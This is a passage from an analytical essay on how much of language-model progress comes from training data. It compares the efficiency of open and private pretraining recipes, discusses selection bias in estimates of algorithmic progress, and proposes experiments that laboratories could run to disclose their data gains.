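In between, open developers fell well behind at least one laboratory. The 2023 models Pythia and Cerebras-GPT needed about ten times as much compute as DeepMind's 2021 Gopher models to reach the same HellaSwag scores, even though Gopher followed Kaplan and colleagues' inefficient rule for model size.

Better data could explain much of the gap. DeepMind's private collection held 2.1 terabytes of text from 4 million books and 2.7 terabytes of news. The Pile, which both open families used, had about 0.1 terabytes from books. Books made up 27% of Gopher's training text and news 10%. But DeepMind may also have tuned its training better.

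At Patel and Han's combined rate of 1.57 times a year, open developers would need five years to close a tenfold gap. Anyone measuring progress from Pythia onward would count the closing of that gap as new research, though DeepMind had the result in 2021. RefinedWeb is a clear case. Several of its filtering rules came from the web portion of Gopher's dataset, so its gain over The Pile includes methods that a private laboratory had been using two years earlier. (DeepMind had published the rules but not the text.)

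However, the tenfold figure probably overstates DeepMind's lead over what open developers could have done. On the common-sense and question-answering tasks in the RefinedWeb paper, models needed about 2.4 times as much compute when trained on The Pile as on C4. If the same ratio applied to HellaSwag, an open model trained on C4 would have trailed Gopher by a factor of about 4. The rest of the gap would come from training on The Pile, which suited HellaSwag badly, instead of C4, whose method had been public since 2019.

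Catching up therefore inflates the gains measured in some periods of the open record much more than in others. Patel and Han found that The Pile did worse than OpenWebText, so a series that began with The Pile in 2021 would show a gain of more than twelvefold in four years, or over 1.86 times a year. Their own series starts before that drop, which removes most of this problem from their six-year total.

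The open developers who adopted quality classifiers in 2024 probably added a good deal, even though this looks like another case of rediscovery because OpenAI had used one for GPT-3 in 2020. In DCLM's experiments, training a classifier on GPT-3-style examples of good text worked far less well than training it on the examples the project chose. OpenAI may have found something similar or better before 2024, but nothing public shows whether it did.

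Catching up should also take less effort than leading, because followers know which ideas worked. That would raise the apparent return on open research even when the measured gain is right. A follower should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their computing costs when they went public in January 2026. MiniMax's spending fitted the pattern, but Z.ai's did not. With only three companies in the comparison, Epoch AI calls the evidence inconclusive.

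### Gains borrowed from private models

The open datasets of 2024 and later depend on models trained on unpublished data. Llama 3 70B graded pages for FineWeb-Edu, GPT-4 wrote much of the text used as positive examples to train DCLM's classifier, and Mistral NeMo rewrote pages for Nemotron-CC. Part of what open developers gained from these models came from the work of the laboratories that trained them, so the open series rises faster than it could have through open research alone.

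Patel and Han's figure includes some borrowing, although they tested no synthetic dataset. Their 2025 dataset, Ultra-FineWeb, relies on a classifier whose examples of good text included the same GPT-4 text that DCLM used and pages graded by a language model. Classifiers seem to have produced most of the twelvefold gain, so borrowing could affect most of it. The size of the effect is hard to estimate, though a grade carries far less information than a rewritten page.

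Anson Ho, at Epoch AI, notes that when a small model learns from a larger one's output, researchers usually count only the small model's training compute, so the saving looks like better software. But the method mainly lets developers reach existing abilities with less compute. It would do less to extend the lead of a laboratory that already has the strongest model, because that laboratory has no better model to copy from.

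Some companies avoid most of this borrowing. Microsoft AI used no text written by language models in pretraining and tried to remove such text from the pages it collected. When language models helped extract text, they could only keep or delete what was already there. Even so, the company used an embedding model from Qwen, Alibaba's model family, to find documents with similar meanings.

### Text that never appears in open datasets

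Private developers can also improve their data by buying or collecting text that outsiders can't get. Patel and Han did not study new sources, material written by paid experts or synthetic text, and most of their datasets are selections from the same Common Crawl archive. That archive supplied about 60% of GPT-3's training data, according to Hall, but the largest developers seem to have since built their own crawlers. Any advantage from private text raises K but is missing from the open series.

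Microsoft AI would probably have gained more from another source of mathematics than from another crawl of ordinary web pages. The company runs its own crawler alongside Common Crawl and licenses material from suppliers. It had 8.1 trillion tokens of general web text after deduplication and trained on only 4.5 trillion. It had only about 0.3 trillion tokens of high-quality mathematics, and the model trained on them more than five times on average.

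These purchases may not count as returns to research. A license for a million textbooks may save a company a lot of compute without anyone learning how to curate data better. That saving belongs in an estimate of how much data contributed to AI progress, but it is weak evidence of what another thousand person-years of curation research would yield.

Unpublished curation methods may differ less from open ones than their secrecy suggests. Microsoft's web pipeline uses Trafilatura, MinHash, rules like Gopher's and a classifier for educational value, all of which also appear in the open datasets. Reflection AI's 1.35-fold lead over DCLM's filter, which was published two years earlier, is small compared with the gains of 2024. But that figure measures only the choice of English web pages and excludes any advantage from better sources.

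Beren Millidge thinks the hidden gains are much larger. His essay *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that a model of GPT-4's size would have been substantially worse than GPT-4 if trained on GPT-3's data, even with enough of it. Because nobody released such a model, people credited the improvement to scale. He also points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 does far better than Meta's Llama 2, although he considers their architecture and training set-up practically identical. This argument by elimination is reasonable, but it can't measure how much the data contributed. Qwen3 also had more training text, later training stages could explain some of its lead, and outsiders can't train on either model's data to check.

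### What two companies say about their private gains

Hidden progress in model recipes would bias the comparison the other way, making recipe research look less productive than it was. Microsoft AI gives a rare account of such progress. It tests each new design on a series of models of increasing size and calculates a compute multiplier over the old design. Across successive versions of its large model, the multiplier reached 1.40 and then 1.69. The final version was mainly larger, and its multiplier stayed at 1.69.

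The company tests its data on the same series of models, but it describes that work mostly through examples and mixture shares and gives no running total like the one for the architecture. Outsiders can therefore see part of the slope for one laboratory's recipe, but almost none of the slope for its data.

In one of the examples, Microsoft trained two models with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens each, changing only the mixture. Each run took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than 40 times as much as the largest runs in the BETR study. The mixture with extra science text led on science early in training, as small experiments had predicted, but the mixture with extra code overtook it about halfway through. Microsoft suspects that the reversal was caused by two science sources with many near-copies, which made up 11.8% of one mixture and 0.3% of the other. Laboratories that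 rely on a multiplier from small runs can therefore choose the wrong dataset, just as outside researchers can.

Magic reported a far larger lead in September 2026, when it said its recipe was more than ten times as compute-efficient as those of the leading open-weight models, whose developers release the finished parameters but often not the data. Magic trained models with roughly 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, measured their bits per byte on text it had kept out of training, and estimated how much compute its recipe needed to match each rival. The table gives the resulting multipliers over three of the rivals.

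| Test text | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private program code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers, all subjects | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Mathematics papers | 21 | 16 | 22 |
| Worked solutions to mathematics problems | 127 | 58 | 15 |

The multipliers for computer science papers are three to seven times those for mathematics papers. A better architecture should help more evenly across subjects. When Microsoft AI increased the number of experts in its models from 256 to 1,024, the gain stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 in every subject it tested. So a good part of Magic's lead in computer science probably comes from choosing more computer science text. Magic wants to build models for programming and AI research, and its results were weaker in areas it gave low priority, such as local news, world knowledge and law.

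These multipliers are also sensitive to small errors. On private code, Magic's models improved from 0.222 to 0.202 bits per byte as compute rose from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP, and to 0.194 with another tenfold increase. Near 0.202, where DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored, a 1% difference in score corresponds to a 1.3- to 1.8-fold difference in compute. Kimi K3 wrote the solutions to the mathematics problems, so a model trained on similar synthetic text would predict them well. This may partly explain why the multipliers on that test range from 15 to 127.

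Magic credits its lead to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, but does not say how much each contributed. Thirty changes that each gave a 1.08-fold saving would together give about a tenfold saving if they combined fully, and outsiders would have trouble noticing any one of them. Magic's result is good evidence of a large private lead in its chosen subjects, but it can't be credited to data research or to research on the other changes until someone separates their effects.

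The comparison also doesn't measure a lead over fully open recipes, because DeepSeek and Moonshot, which makes Kimi, keep their training data private. Nemotron 3 Ultra is a closer stand-in for open data, since Nvidia releases much of its training data. Other companies' leads may be much smaller than Magic's. Meta estimates that its Muse Spark was 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2, and Kimi K3 was 2.5 times as efficient.

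### Why finished models don't settle it

Comparisons of released models can still be biased, even though they include private recipes without anyone having to disclose them. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how, using a study led by Ho that estimated that software becomes about three times as efficient each year. That study assumed that software quality depends only on the date, so every laboratory has equally good software in a given year.

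In a simplified version that considers only the amount of training data, the true relation is

ln L = b − β ln D − gt − βε,

where L is the loss, D the number of training tokens, t the year and ε a laboratory's unobserved advantage over others in the same year. The constant b sets the starting level, and the yearly rate of progress is g/β. The study left out ε. If better laboratories also train on more data, the analysis credits their good software to the size of their datasets. The estimate of β is then too high and the rate of progress too low. The opposite happens if a laboratory with better software can lead the market with less data and therefore uses less.

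Whitfill doesn't know which effect is stronger, but one comparison suggests that the published rate is too high. Experiments with fixed software put β at about 0.37, while the study of finished models estimated 0.04. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the study overstated the rate about ninefold, so a rate of three times a year would shrink to 3^(1/9), or 1.13, times a year. Whitfill calls this a first pass because the two kinds of study differ in other ways. Ho's team attributed the discrepancy to the scale of the models in its data, but Ho accepts that the objection could be devastating.

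Simulations show that the distortion can be large in either direction. Whitfill kept the actual years and dataset sizes, set true progress at 45% a year, and varied the correlation between a laboratory's software advantage and the size of its dataset. The standard method gave an estimate of 16.5% a year when the correlation was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

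Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, relax the assumption of equal software by giving each major developer its own efficiency factor. They analyzed 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Relative to small developers, Microsoft's factor was 60.5 and DeepSeek's was 2.3. Microsoft's may be high partly because its best-known models of the period, the small Phi series, were trained heavily on text written by larger models. Progress shared by all developers was a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods in the data, or about 3.5 times a year.

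This study is much better suited to measuring a constant gap between developers than a difference in how fast they improve. It gives each developer a single factor for the whole period, which assumes that a company's lead never changes. If a laboratory pulled ahead during 2024, the change would be counted among the unexplained differences between its models. Those differences are large. Within a single company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. The study also combines high-quality datasets, engineering skill and later training methods in the same company factor, so it can't compare the effects of data and architecture.

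Patel and Han's experiment avoids Whitfill's objection because they chose the compute, data and recipe for every run. But they could test only what developers had published.

### What disclosure would settle the matter

Current laws don't require developers to disclose how much compute their training data saved, and even a perfect list of sources would not reveal it. California and the European Union require developers to publish summaries of their training data, mainly so that copyright holders and others can protect their interests. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, objects that such rules leave the practices, standards and reasons behind a dataset hidden. California's law requires only high-level summaries (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*), and Elon Musk's company xAI is fighting even that requirement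 in court.

A laboratory could supply that number without releasing any text. It would keep its pretraining data and model recipe from each year, then train the old and new recipes on the old and new data at several compute budgets. The four runs at each budget would separate the data gain from the recipe gain and show whether changing both yields as much as the separate gains imply. Repeating the test as budgets grow would show how each gain changes with scale. An outside group should hold the test texts and include subjects that the laboratory doesn't prioritize, since Magic's multipliers vary widely between subjects.

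To connect the private trend to the public one, the laboratory would also use its recipe to train on an open dataset from each year. The ratio between the open and private data would give K directly, as Reflection AI's figure of 1.35 does for one part of one dataset. Ratios from two different years would show whether the lead was growing. Comparing the returns would also require disclosing how many people and how much experimental compute each kind of research used.

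Companies that have deleted old datasets could start now and report the change after a year. Four runs of about 10²² FLOP each would use only about 0.6% of the GPU-hours in a representative large training run, so the compute required is a weak reason to refuse. Competition is a better reason, because rivals could learn from even a bare multiplier how much they stand to gain by working on their data.
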